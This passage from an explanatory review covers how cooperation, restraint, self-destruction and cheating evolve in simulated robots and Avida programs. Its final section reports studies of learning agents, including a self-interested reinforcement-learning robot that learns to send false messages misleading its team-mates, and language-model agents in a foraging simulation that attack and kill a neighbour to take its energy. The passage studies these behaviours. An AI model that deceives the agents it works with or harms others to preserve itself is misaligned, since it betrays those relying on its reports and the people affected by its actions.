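Although the pick in step 3 is random, selection still occurs because a genome that reaches more stores has more chances to be picked. Suppose one genome is alone in the stores of two agents, while two other genomes share the store of a third agent. The first two agents will both pick the first genome, so it gets two new carriers. The other two genomes get half a carrier each on average.

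A genome that isn't passed to another agent disappears at the end of its carrier's lifetime, however well the carrier was doing. How an agent moves therefore directly affects its reproduction.

### Food that grows back

The simulated arena held 100 agents and 800 food items, each containing 50 units of energy. An agent used one unit per step and could store up to 800 units. If its battery ran out, it lost its genome and stood still until it received another. Its network had eleven inputs: eight proximity sensors, the battery level, and the direction and distance of the nearest food. Two of the three outputs drove the motors, and the third set how much of a food item the agent ate.

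An item disappeared as soon as an agent had eaten any of it, and grew back after a delay that depended on the amount eaten:

delay = (energy eaten / 50) × maximum delay

With a maximum delay of 100 steps, eating all 50 units of an item removed it for 100 steps, and eating 20 units removed it for 40. Montanier and Bredeche tried 16 maximum delays between 25 and 400 steps, and ran each setting 600 times, with 800 generations per run.

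They intended this as a case of the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more until none is left. Restraint would help the whole population, but agents that took everything could outcompete the restrained ones. *In the Light of Evolution* (2011), a volume on cooperation and conflict, describes this as the basic problem for restraint and other kinds of altruism.

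To measure restraint, the researchers calculated how much energy an agent could have taken from an item but did not:

cost = max(0, min(50, capacity − charge) − energy eaten)

Here, capacity is the most energy the battery can hold, and charge is the energy it holds at that moment. Suppose an item contains 50 units. An agent with room for 100 more units could take all 50, so if it takes only 20, the cost is 30. An agent with room for only 10 units that takes 10 has a cost of zero, even though it leaves 40 behind, because it could not have stored more.

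### When the agents held back

At maximum delays below 100 steps, the median cost was close to zero. At 100 steps or more, it was positive and changed little as delays grew longer and fewer agents stayed active. Montanier and Bredeche call these agents "greedy" but altruistic, because they showed restraint only when the environment required it.

Part of this contrast may come from how it was measured. Where food is plentiful, batteries are usually nearly full, and an agent with room for only five units can't forgo more than five. An agent that always eats 20 units might therefore look greedy in an easy environment and altruistic in a harsh one. Testing agents from both environments with equally charged batteries would show whether their eating habits had diverged.

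It is also unclear how much the agents gained from restraint. An agent that eats 20 units instead of 50 gives up 30, and with a maximum delay of 100 steps, the item returns 60 steps sooner. An item can supply at most 50 units per 100 steps, so those 60 steps are worth at most 30 units to the agents that eat from it later. Measured in energy, the benefit never exceeds the cost, so by Hamilton's rule restraint should not spread even among clones.

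Energy is only a stand-in for fitness, however, and a unit can be worth more to one agent than to another. An agent with more than 400 units can finish its lifetime without eating again, while a nearly empty one may stop before it has passed on its genome. The first could help the second by showing restraint, and lose little or nothing itself. An agent might also return to the same item once it had regrown, so leaving food could be prudent rather than altruistic. Altruism is defined by its effect on the number of copies a genome leaves, and Montanier and Bredeche did not measure that effect for restraint.

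Another of their experiments suggests that the populations restrained themselves more than was good for survival. The researchers let agents evolve for 1,000 generations at a maximum delay of 400 steps, then halved the maximum. The number of active agents rose quickly while the cost fell, so for a while less restrained populations kept more agents active. Over the following generations the cost climbed again, and the number of active agents declined to the level usual for the new setting.

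The researchers suggest a trade-off between survival and the stability of evolution. During the brief improvement, fewer of the genomes from ten generations earlier still had descendants, so a smaller number of lineages was taking over. The researchers could not explain why these lineages failed to last. The improvement itself is less puzzling, since eating less at a time does not increase the total food the arena can produce. Fuller batteries could also explain some of the initial fall in the measured cost.

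### Similar genomes and short journeys

Montanier and Bredeche next tested whether relatedness affected restraint by changing how an agent chose its next genome. The agent now compared three genomes from its store and took the one most similar to the genome it had just deleted, instead of picking one at random. They ran this version 200 times at each of two maximum delays, 200 and 400 steps. The cost roughly doubled at both delays. About as many populations died out as before, but fewer agents stayed active.

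The researchers see this as confirming the link between relatedness and altruism. The result suggests such a link, but a preference for familiar genomes may make the whole population more uniform as well as making neighbours more alike. Only greater similarity between neighbours would raise r, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

Relatives can also end up together because agents don't travel far, so theory predicts that altruists should disperse less. Montanier and Bredeche (2013) tested this in *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion* by fixing how much food the agents left and letting only their movement evolve. Agents always left 5 of the 50 units in some populations and 40 in others. The researchers ran each version 500 times. Food was plentiful for the first 1,000 generations, and then the maximum delay rose by 80 steps every ten generations until the populations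 died out.

At first, the results contradicted the prediction. In harsh conditions, the agents that left 40 units covered more ground than those that left 5, probably because they had to find more food. An agent that eats 10 units at a time needs 40 items to last 400 steps, while one that eats 45 needs nine.

To remove such differences, the researchers replayed evolved genomes from both versions in the same easy environment, where all the agents ate whole items, exchanged no genomes, and kept moving even with an empty battery. The agents that had evolved with greater restraint covered significantly less ground and met others less often. In a typical run, more of them circled within one area.

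This supports the predicted association between restraint and staying in one area, though kinship need not be the cause. If an agent leaves 40 units of an item behind, the item returns after a fifth of the maximum delay, so the agent may benefit from circling back. Staying in one area could therefore evolve because it keeps relatives together or because it suits this way of feeding.

In a third version, the agents' eating could also evolve. The cost stayed at zero while food was plentiful, then rose to about 5 as the delays grew and remained near that level. Fixing the cost at 5 kept the most populations alive for a long time, but from about step 600,000, more survived with it fixed at 40. By then the maximum delay was about 4,000 steps, so all 800 items could supply only ten units per step, enough for ten agents. Taking small portions could not raise that limit, but it may have spread the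 food among more agents.

The populations that could evolve their eating did not move towards the higher level of restraint, even though it would probably have kept more of them alive at this stage. mEDEA selects genomes only for how well they spread from one agent to another, and a genome can spread well while its population heads for extinction. Still, the freely evolving populations were almost never the worst of the three, and Montanier and Bredeche regard this versatility as an advantage when nobody knows in advance how harsh conditions will be.

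### Programs that copy themselves

The other system, Avida, contains no robots. Its organisms are short computer programs that live on a grid, one to a cell, and carry the instructions for copying themselves. Copying errors are the mutations. When a program divides, its offspring normally goes into a neighbouring cell and overwrites any program already there. Experimenters who want a well-mixed population can have offspring placed in random cells instead, according to the International Society for Artificial Life. Programs that copy themselves faster, or have fewer of their copies overwritten, become more common.

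Avida does not reward altruism itself. To study altruism, researchers add instructions that help or harm other programs, and programs can acquire these instructions through mutation. Researchers choose what each instruction does, including what the program running it loses and which programs benefit, but programs have to evolve to use it. Avida is like the food-sharing experiment in that researchers fix the gains and losses, and like mEDEA in that they do not rank the programs.

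In some of these experiments, programs destroy themselves. Prudence might explain the restraint of the mEDEA agents, since an agent that leaves food may later recover some of the energy it gives up. It cannot explain self-destruction, because a program that destroys itself before dividing leaves no descendants and cannot benefit later. If an instruction for self-destruction becomes common, either the deaths help other programs that carry it, or it spreads by chance or alongside a useful mutation.

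### Exploding to make room for relatives

Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* burst and release a toxin called colicin. It kills nearby bacteria that lack resistance, but the burst cell's relatives are usually resistant and benefit from having fewer competitors. In 2004, Goings and colleagues modelled this in Avida. *More Bang For Your Buck* (Johnson, Strauss and colleagues, 2014) reports that self-destruction could evolve in this model even though the programs could not communicate. It was most likely to evolve where programs lived close to their relatives, and less likely in well-mixed populations.

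Each time a program executed the instruction, it had a 5 per cent chance of exploding, so most carriers survived to copy the instruction. If the instruction had always caused an explosion, a program that executed it before dividing could never have passed it on.

An explosion killed every program in the surrounding 5 by 5 block of cells that differed from the exploding one by four or more instructions, so it was wasted if no competitors were nearby. Johnson and colleagues therefore added a check based on quorum sensing in bacteria. Before exploding, a program could check whether the share of neighbouring cells occupied by relatives was below a threshold, which could itself evolve. The check could not distinguish strangers from empty cells, so a program might still explode when there were no competitors to kill.

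The programs evolved to use both instructions. By the end, they executed the conditional explosion a median of 2 times each and the check about once, compared with 0.04 times for an instruction that did nothing. Two attempts give a program at most a 10 per cent chance of exploding. Programs that could check their surroundings killed more competitors per explosion than those that could not, and outcompeted them when the researchers put the two kinds together.

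### Whether helping kin is enough

Many single-celled organisms have some form of programmed cell death, in which the cell destroys itself through its own processes. Biologists disagree about how this began. It may have spread because it helped relatives, but it could also be left over from an earlier environment, a side effect of a useful gene, or a malfunction. Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, used Avida to test whether the benefit to relatives alone would be enough for it to spread.

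The researchers tested two kinds of death, again with a 5 per cent chance of success at each attempt. In one version, death made the offspring of relatives within two cells run five times as fast. In the other, it slowed the offspring of unrelated programs to a fifth of their normal speed. Programs normally counted as relatives if they differed in no more than three of their 100 instructions. In the controls, a program could still kill itself, but its death had no effect on its neighbours. They ran 30 replicates of each version for about 2,000 generations.

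Only 0.09 per cent of programs executed the death instruction in the controls, compared with 7.11 per cent when death harmed unrelated programs. When death helped relatives, the paper gives two figures for the same setting, 12.52 and 10.32 per cent. Both are more than a hundred times the control figure. Since only the effect on neighbours differed, this is strong evidence that benefits to kin were enough for self-destruction to evolve. Deaths were much rarer than attempts. If each program that executed the instruction did so once, well under 1 per cent of the population died this way.

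Self-destruction was more common on average when it helped relatives than when it harmed others, but the helpful form evolved less consistently. In some replicates it did not evolve at all, under conditions where the harmful form was always used to some extent.

The experiment shows that kin selection can produce programmed death, but not how often it has done so in living cells. *The concepts and origins of cell mortality*, a 2023 review, argues that kin or group selection may maintain programmed death in some lineages, while in others it is a side effect of starvation or another stress. Vostinar and colleagues also gave their programs perfect, automatic kin recognition, which the Lausanne robots lacked.

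### Cheats that take help meant for kin

Kin recognition can fail because a close relative may not carry the gene for helping. In Avida, a single mutation can replace the death instruction and leave the other 99 instructions unchanged. The mutant still counts as kin, so it benefits when its relatives kill themselves, but it never dies for them. Vostinar and colleagues call such programs cheats.

The number of cheats that benefit depends on how strictly the software defines kin. The researchers varied the number of differences allowed between kin from 0, where only exact copies counted, to 100, where every program did.

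| Differences allowed between kin | Programs attempting death when it helps kin | Programs attempting death when it harms others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.58% | 7.33% |
| 3 | 10.32% | 7.11% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

When death helped relatives, an intermediate limit on who counted as a relative worked best. Early in evolution, each death at a limit of 3 benefited almost 20 of the 24 surrounding programs on average, compared with about seven at a limit of 0, so a looser limit helped self-destruction get started. But looser limits also helped more cheats, the programs without the death instruction. Somewhat later, each death benefited about five cheats at a limit of 3 and about 18 at a limit of 100. With no limit, cheats received as much help as other programs without sacrificing themselves, and self-destruction almost disappeared.

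A new cheat differs from its parent by only one instruction, so a limit of 3 doesn't exclude it. But its descendants accumulate mutations, and once they differ from the helpers by more than three instructions, they no longer benefit from the help.

When death harmed others, a strict definition of kin was better from the start, because the behaviour works only if there are strangers to harm. Early on, each death affected about 14 neighbours at a limit of 0 and fewer than one at a limit of 3, but by the end programs attempted the behaviour about equally often at both limits. At a limit of 100 there were no strangers, so death was useless.

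### How cheats displace their own relatives

Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, studied cheating when the altruist's sacrifice was much smaller than death. A program could donate energy to a neighbour, which let the neighbour run faster. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the neighbour 50, and a program could donate up to 100 times. Every experiment had 50 replicates.

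Programs evolved to donate to their parents and offspring almost as often as the software allowed, while selection worked against donating to random neighbours. When another instruction let them donate to any neighbour that was at least 85 per cent genetically similar, they each used it about 90 times and donated to parents and offspring fewer than 10 times. Similarity was the better guide to shared genes because the programs reproduced sexually with random partners, so parents and offspring could differ considerably.

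Clune and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why cheats did not ruin this system. Suppose a mutant program donates less than its relatives do. Its closest relatives still recognise it as kin and donate to it, so it outcompetes them and its descendants replace them. The cheats are then surrounded by other cheats and receive little. More distant relatives, which never recognised them as kin, keep helping one another and eventually displace the cheats.

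Cheating therefore benefits the cheats only until they have replaced the programs they exploit. Clune and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Goings and colleagues, *Kin selection: The rise and fall of kin-cheaters*, on this point. The argument holds only if there are other groups that the cheats have not yet invaded.

### Recognising the gene itself

If cheats exploit the fact that relatives don't always share the same genes, help should work better when it goes only to carriers of the helping gene. Biologists call a gene that directs help this way a green beard, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Clune and colleagues added an instruction to Avida that donated only to neighbours that had the same instruction and had executed it at least once. The software checked this by running every new program in a separate test environment.

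Selection still favoured donating to genetically similar neighbours, which surprised the researchers. The green-beard instruction identified other donors perfectly but ignored how much they donated. A program could qualify for help by donating once and then receive far more than it gave.

The researchers tested this explanation by requiring 1, 25, 50 or 100 donations before a program could receive any. In each case, selection favored programs that made about the required number and few more. When the requirement was 100, the most the software allowed, the green-beard instruction was more successful than donating to kin or to similar programs.

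In a final version with no fixed minimum, programs donated only to neighbours that donated exactly as often as they did, as if the colour of the beard showed how generous its wearer was. A mutant that gave less could receive help only from others that gave equally little. Donations rose almost to the maximum and stayed high for thousands of generations.

In this version, turning a donor's genome into the recipient's would have taken about 53 changes on average, compared with 14 when programs donated to parents and offspring. Kinship had mattered in the earlier experiments because it indicated that the recipient probably carried the same gene and helped to a similar extent. The programs no longer needed it once they had a more reliable sign. Clune and colleagues doubt that living organisms use this mechanism, because a single mutation would have to change how much an organism helps, the marker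 that shows it, and which markers it responds to.

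## When cooperation fails to evolve although everyone would gain

In the Avida experiments, cheats undermined cooperation by taking help without giving any. Cooperation can also fail to evolve where nobody gains by cheating. Suppose two predators can bring down large prey only by hunting together, and both then eat far better than they would alone. This cooperation is mutualism, so it can persist among strangers, unlike the food sharing that robots evolved only among relatives. But the first predator to hunt large prey has no partner, so it gets nothing.

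### The stag hunt

Game theorists call this situation the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, although any of them would leave to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, contrasts it with the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. In the stag hunt, each player does best by hunting the same animal as the other player.

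Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, turned the story into an experiment with simulated robots. A hunter earned 50 points for catching a hare, with or without a partner. Two hunters that caught a stag together earned 500 points each, but a hunter that caught one alone earned nothing.

With these rewards, a robot that deserts its partner to chase a hare gets 50 points instead of 500. Joint hunting is therefore stable once it exists, but it is hard to start, because a single stag hunter never meets another and scores nothing. If a robot's partner hunts stags with probability p, hunting stags earns the robot 500p points on average, against 50 for hunting hares, so it is better only when p is above 0.1. In a population of 20 with random partners, this takes three stag hunters, each of which meets another in 2 out of 19 pairings.

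This is a fairly easy stag hunt compared with Skyrms's example. There, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and hunting stag alone 0, so hunting stag is better only if the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same.

### Hunters with 410 genes

The robots hunted in pairs in a square arena 800 units wide, where nine hares and nine stags stood still. To catch an animal, a robot had to stay close to it for 800 of the trial's 20,000 time steps. The catch counted as joint if the second robot was also close on the last of these steps. A new animal of the same kind then appeared somewhere else.

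A robot on its own could catch at most 25 hares in a trial, for 1,250 points. Catching three stags with a partner earned each robot 1,500 points, so a pair could waste most of a trial and still each score more than a lone robot could.

Each robot was 14 units across, with 12 proximity sensors and a forward-facing camera. The camera's 12 rays were spread over 90 degrees, and each registered the type and distance of the first hunter, hare or stag in its path. These inputs fed into eight hidden neurons, which connected to two outputs for the wheels. The genome held 410 weights. The paper lists 61 inputs, which would need more than 500 weights, but a later paper by the same researchers lists 49 for a very similar robot, which matches the 410.

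Each population had 20 robots and evolved for 3,000 generations. Each robot hunted with five randomly chosen partners, in five trials with each, and its chance of leaving offspring was proportional to its average score. Each offspring was a copy of one parent, with about two weights mutated on average. Every version of the experiment had 30 replicates.

### One gene against hundreds

Bernard and colleagues first let the robots evolve in an arena with only hares, so that they became good at hunting alone, and then added the stags. In 29 of the 30 populations, the robots kept hunting only hares. In the other population, they caught some stags together, but stags made up less than 30 per cent of their prey.

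The researchers then ran the same game in the form theorists normally use, without arenas or neural networks. A single gene with two variants determined whether an individual hunted hares or stags. All 30 populations began by hunting hares, then switched to stags and kept hunting them.

In the one-gene model, a single mutation produces a perfect stag hunter, which no single mutation did in the robots. Chance can then bring the number of stag hunters in a small model population up to the threshold, after which selection spreads the behavior.

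Starting from random genomes made little difference. One population became clearly cooperative, and in two others stags made up half of the prey. The one-gene model again reached cooperation in every run.

### Removing the risk and pairing clones

Robots might fail to evolve stag hunting because they lose too much when a hunt fails, because their partners have different genes, or because hunting together is a hard skill to evolve. Two more versions of the experiment help separate these causes.

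In one experiment, a stag caught alone was worth 50 points, the same as a hare, so hunting stags no longer carried any risk. Cooperation became significantly more common, but the robots in 25 of the 30 populations still hunted both kinds of prey alone.

This result is the best evidence that risk was not the main obstacle. In these populations, a robot that followed its partner would often have found it at a stag, and joining it would have earned both of them 500 points instead of 50. A single follower could have gained this way even if no other robot changed. Yet following seldom evolved, probably because few mutations made a robot follow well without making it worse at hunting on its own.

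Risk can determine whether agents cooperate when they don't have to learn how to hunt. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), pairs of learning agents chose between "hare" and "stag" as ready-made actions. The most risk-averse pairs settled on hares, with a combined return of about 20, while the least risk-averse settled on stags, with about 60.

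In the other version, Bernard and colleagues always paired a robot with its own clone, so a mutant that preferred stags had a partner that did too. Cooperation evolved more often, but still not in most populations of hare hunters.

| Partners | Starting population | Points for a stag caught alone | Outcome in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Hare hunters | 0 | 1 run with some joint stag hunting (under 30% of prey) |
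| Unrelated | Random genomes | 0 | 1 clearly cooperative; 2 with stags as half of the prey |
| Unrelated | Hare hunters | 50 | 2 switched completely to stags; 3 more caught mostly stags, many of them jointly |
| Clones | Hare hunters | 0 | 4 cooperative; 2 more with stags as over 75% of the prey |
| Clones | Random genomes | 0 | 12 with stags as over 50% of the prey |

The paper's abstract reports that cooperation evolved in 20 per cent of simulations with related hunters and 3 per cent with unrelated ones. These figures match only the populations that began as hare hunters, where cooperation evolved in 6 of 30 for clones and 1 of 30 for unrelated robots. The two figures also reflect different standards for cooperation, since stags were the main prey in all six clone populations but a minority of the prey in the one unrelated population. If cooperation means catching mostly stags, the figure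 for unrelated robots is zero. Clone populations that began with random genomes evolved cooperation in 40 per cent of runs, perhaps because they had no well-tuned hare hunting for a mutation to disrupt.

Clones may cooperate less effectively even though they reach cooperation more easily. *Evolution of Cooperation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) compared clones with non-clonal pairs in a two-robot foraging task. Clones evolved cooperation more often, but non-clonal pairs consistently scored higher when the partners evolved different behaviours.

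### Why preferring stags is not enough

Suppose a mutation made both robots in a pair hunt only stags, but each still picked one of the nine stags at random. They would pick the same one about once in nine hunts, so each would average about 56 points per hunt, barely more than the 50 for a hare. Nearly all the benefit of hunting stags depends on both robots choosing the same one.

By the same rough calculation, two such robots would average 167 points per hunt with three stags in the arena, but only 33 with 15. Bernard and colleagues tested both densities, adding an equal number of hares each time. Stags made up more than 30 per cent of the prey caught in 9 of 30 runs with three of each animal, but cooperation never evolved with 15 of each.

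To hunt together reliably, a robot has to prefer stags to hares, keep track of its partner, and end up at the same stag. In every cooperative run, the robots evolved to do this by circling each other while drifting towards a stag, which kept each in the other's narrow field of view.

Selection can't easily build this behaviour in steps. A robot that prefers stags but ignores its partner catches them alone and earns nothing. One that circles its partner but still prefers hares loses time it could have spent hunting. Several mutations have to occur together, and in several robots, before any robot benefits.

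*Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem* (André, 2023) generalises this point. Some strategies depend on abilities that are useful only if others already have them. A population that starts with such a strategy can keep it, but one that starts without it can't reach it through a series of small mutations, because each mutation has to be an advantage when it appears. The argument assumes that large useful mutations are too rare to matter, which is standard in biology but not true of a one-gene model.

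### How following a partner removes the trap

The same researchers later found a coordination game in which robots often escaped the worse outcome. In *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium*, Bernard, Bredeche and André (2020) replaced the hares with boars, which, like stags, took two robots to catch. Each hunter got 125 points for a boar and 250 for a stag, while a robot hunting alone got nothing. The researchers first made stags worthless and evolved boar hunters for 3,000 generations, then restored the stags' value and continued for another 6,000. In each generation they kept the ten best robots and added ten mutants, which left less to chance than their 2016 method.

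None of the 30 populations switched to hunting stags when the arena held one boar and one stag, but 12 did when it held nine of each.

The more complicated arena made the switch easier because robots that respond to each other catch more boars there. With only one boar, a robot can drive straight to it and rely on its partner to do the same, but with nine, the two have to go to the same one. In the 12 successful populations, the robots had evolved to circle each other, much as in 2016. When one reached an animal, the other usually soon joined it.

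As a side effect of this behaviour, a mutant attracted to stags now brought its partner along, even though the partner lacked the mutation. One mutation could therefore change what both robots hunted. Geneticists call it an indirect genetic effect when a gene in one individual changes the behaviour of another.

In a third version, mutation could also duplicate a robot's entire neural network, and the two copies evolved separately. When two robots with double networks met, the software had one use its first network and the other its second. In all 30 populations, one network evolved to lead the way to an animal and the other to keep the leader in view and join it there. After the researchers restored the value of stags, 22 of the 30 populations switched to hunting stags.

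A short calculation shows why following matters so much. Suppose a mutant leader picks a stag with probability P and a boar otherwise, and its partner always follows. Its average reward per hunt is

250P + 125(1 − P) = 125 + 125P,

which rises with every increase in P. If its partner instead always went to a boar, the mutant would succeed only when it did the same, and would average 125(1 − P). For P = 0.1, the mutant gets 137.5 points with a follower and 112.5 without one, while an ordinary boar hunter gets 125. A slight preference for stags is therefore an advantage in the first case and a handicap in the second.

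Mutation produced little more than slight preferences for hunting stags. Bernard and colleagues generated 100,000 random mutants of a well-adapted boar hunter and found only 192 with more than a 1 per cent chance of hunting stags. None hunted stags exclusively. For stag hunting to evolve, partial changes towards it had to be beneficial, and following made them so.

The researchers conclude that boar hunting is no longer an equilibrium among leaders and followers, so selection alone should lead to pure stag hunting. This is true if followers follow perfectly, but eight of the 30 populations with leaders and followers had not switched to stag hunting after 6,000 generations. Either the followers followed imperfectly or the right mutations were too rare.

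A population can also switch from boars to stags by chance. The researchers returned to the 2016 selection method, in which luck plays a larger part, and ran 12 populations of boar hunters for 12,000 generations in the arena with one animal of each kind. About half came to hunt mostly stags and some boars, but they earned less than the boar hunters they descended from, because harmful mutations had also spread by chance.

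The 2020 experiment doesn't solve the problem from the 2016 experiment, because boar hunters, unlike hare hunters, already depended on a partner. Following evolved because it helped robots catch boars, and it then happened to help them catch stags too. A robot among hare hunters gains nothing by following. The two experiments suggest that moving from one form of cooperation to a better one is much easier than starting to cooperate.

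If so, starting with a simpler joint task could help. *Evolution of Cooperation in Evolutionary Robotics* reports that transferring coordination skills from an easier task made cooperation significantly more likely to evolve in non-clonal pairs.

### What abstract games leave out

The one-gene model made cooperation look too easy to evolve because it assumed that a mutant would immediately know how to hunt with a partner. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, found the same problem with models of reciprocity, in which individuals help those that have helped them. These models predict that reciprocity will evolve easily, but biologists have found few examples outside humans.

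In one simulation, two robots foraged together, and each occasionally got stuck. A robot could free its partner five times faster than the partner would get free by itself, but it lost foraging time by helping. One input to its network recorded how often the partner had helped. In ten runs of 2,000 generations, unrelated robots never evolved to use this information.

Reciprocity was possible and advantageous in this world. The researchers bred reciprocating robots by rewarding the behaviour directly, and when they added about one of these robots per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. But the most similar selfish and reciprocating genomes they could find differed in 15 of the 182 weights. When they assumed that a single mutation separated the two strategies, reciprocity evolved, as the abstract models predict.

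Abstract games can also make cooperation look harder to evolve than it is. According to Skyrms, standard models predict that a population of hare hunters will never switch to stags by selection alone. If small random errors are added, then with Skyrms's payoffs the population still spends almost all its time hunting hares. These models treat each player's choice as fixed by its own strategy, so a mutant always faces partners that behave as before. In the boar and stag game, the mutant robot's partners changed their behaviour in response to it, and cooperation could evolve. Skyrms describes another way for cooperation to spread, in which players learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters come to pair up with one another and do well, and the other players then imitate them.

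The results of robot simulations depend partly on their built-in assumptions. In the 2020 experiment, letting networks duplicate raised the number of successful populations from 12 to 22, although the prey and the rewards stayed the same. The number of genomes tested also matters. Each run produced ten mutants per generation for 6,000 generations, or 60,000 new genomes, which is fewer than the 100,000 mutants among which the researchers found no pure stag hunter. A natural population of millions would produce that many in a single generation, so a transition that is nearly impossible for 20 robots may not be for animals.

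## Deception and sharing in agents that learn: simulated robots and language models

The evolved robots could change only from one generation to the next. Most artificial agents in use today learn instead, with software adjusting their weights in small steps towards more reward. Learning can produce behaviour that mutation rarely would, but conflicts of interest may shape learned behaviour in much the same way as evolved behaviour.

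Two studies from 2019 and 2020 tested this with simulated agents that had no knowledge of language or people. Most later work uses language models, whose training text contains many examples of lying, sharing and revenge. This makes it hard to tell whether the incentives produced a behavior or the model already tended toward it.

### A simulated robot that learned to send false messages

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. The robots moved around a grid and exchanged messages with others in range. Each message was a list of numbers that a neural network computed from what the robot could see.

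In two of the three tasks, six robots had to cover an area, and a robot earned a reward each time it was the first to visit a cell. In one of these, only cells on the right-hand side of the grid counted. In the third task, 16 robots each had to reach their own goal, and no two could occupy the same cell.

The researchers first trained the whole team to maximise its total reward. They then replaced one robot with a self-interested one, which learned to maximise only its own reward while the other robots' networks stayed fixed. This robot could send messages in only one of the two versions of the experiment. Finally, they let the rest of the team resume learning.

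| Task | Self-interested robot, silent | Self-interested robot, sending messages | Team-mates of the silent robot | Team-mates of the sending robot | Team-mates after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the whole area | 45.5 | 103.7 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Covering one side | 27.6 | 90.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching a goal | 17.8 | 37.7 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Sending messages raised the self-interested robot's average reward by 112 to 229 per cent, while its team-mates earned less than they did alongside a silent one. This meets the definition of functional deception, with learning in place of selection. The evidence is also more direct than in the 2007 lamp experiment, because the team-mates had identical networks whether the robot sent messages or was silent, whereas the control populations in the lamp experiment had evolved separately for 500 generations.

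To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct a robot's view from its messages. The cooperative robots' messages matched what those robots had seen. The self-interested robot's messages misrepresented which cells it had covered, which made its team-mates' own estimates of the covered area wrong. When the researchers divided the grid so that the robots did not compete for the same cells, the messages made no difference to any robot's reward.

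The researchers stress that they did not program the robot to be adversarial, only to disregard the rewards of others. This is true, but the learning rule made manipulation easy to find. It changed the self-interested robot's weights in the direction

g = E[Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ) · A],

where E is an average over many trials, πⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability that robot j takes the action it took, ∇ is the change in the self-interested robot's weights that raises this probability fastest, and A is how much better than expected the self-interested robot did. The sum covers *every* robot in the team. The software therefore calculated how to alter the messages so that team-mates would act in ways that benefited the sender. A mutation in an evolved robot's lamp weights has no such guidance.

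Once the other robots resumed learning, their earnings recovered to 91 to 96 per cent of the original team's. The self-interested robot then did worse in every task than it had when silent. But the researchers did not test what happens when both sides keep learning, so the robot may have had no chance to find new ways to mislead. In the Lausanne populations, both sides could adapt throughout, and neither the hiding of food nor the attraction to light disappeared.

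### Learning from an evolved inner reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) combined evolution and learning in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Their agents learned how to act during their lifetimes, while evolution changed what they found rewarding.

Groups of five agents played two games on a grid. In Cleanup, they collected apples that stopped growing if a nearby body of water became too dirty. Cleaning it earned nothing, and an agent that cleaned had to leave the apples to others. In Harvest, apples grew back only if other apples remained nearby, so fast picking soon ruined the orchard. An agent's total reward was

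total reward = reward from the game + inner reward.

A network with two hidden neurons calculated the inner reward from how much each of the five players had recently earned. Depending on the network's weights, an agent could receive an inner reward when others did well or when they did badly. These weights evolved in a population of 50 agents. Fitness counted only the reward from the game, so an inner reward for helping did not in itself raise an agent's fitness.

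| Inner reward | Choice of partners | Score by which inner rewards spread | Apples collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | Almost none in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | By cooperativeness | – | The same |
| Each agent has its own | Random | The agent's own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own | By cooperativeness | The agent's own | Many in both |
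| One for all five players | Random | The group's total | Many in both |

These results fit the theory of kin and group selection, because agents collected many apples only when the benefits of cleaning or restraint went mostly to others with a similar inner reward. Grouping cooperative agents together did not help agents without an inner reward, probably because each still learned during its lifetime that cleaning earned nothing.

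The arrangement in the last row changed two things at once. All five players had the same inner reward, as clones would, and the software selected that reward by the group's total. In the 2007 robot experiment, either clones or group selection was enough for useful signals to evolve. Wang and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so their experiment does not show whether one would have been enough here.

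They also supplied information that agents in nature would have to obtain for themselves. Every inner reward depended on perfect knowledge of what the other players earned. In Cleanup, the software sorted agents by how much they had cleaned, which no agent could fake. In Harvest, it counted agents as cooperative if they had earned less than their group's average, though such agents might just have been bad at finding apples.

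### Sharing and killing in foraging worlds

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. Researchers turn one into an agent by describing its situation in a written prompt and using software to carry out the action named in its reply. Such an agent can share food or attack a rival on its first move, without generations of practice.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30 by 30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of foraging. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce, and it died if it ran out. Agents could also give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take theirs.

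In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers tested eight models with the standard prompt, then again with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, standard prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt | Trials with sharing, standard prompt | Trials with sharing, "game" prompt |
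|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

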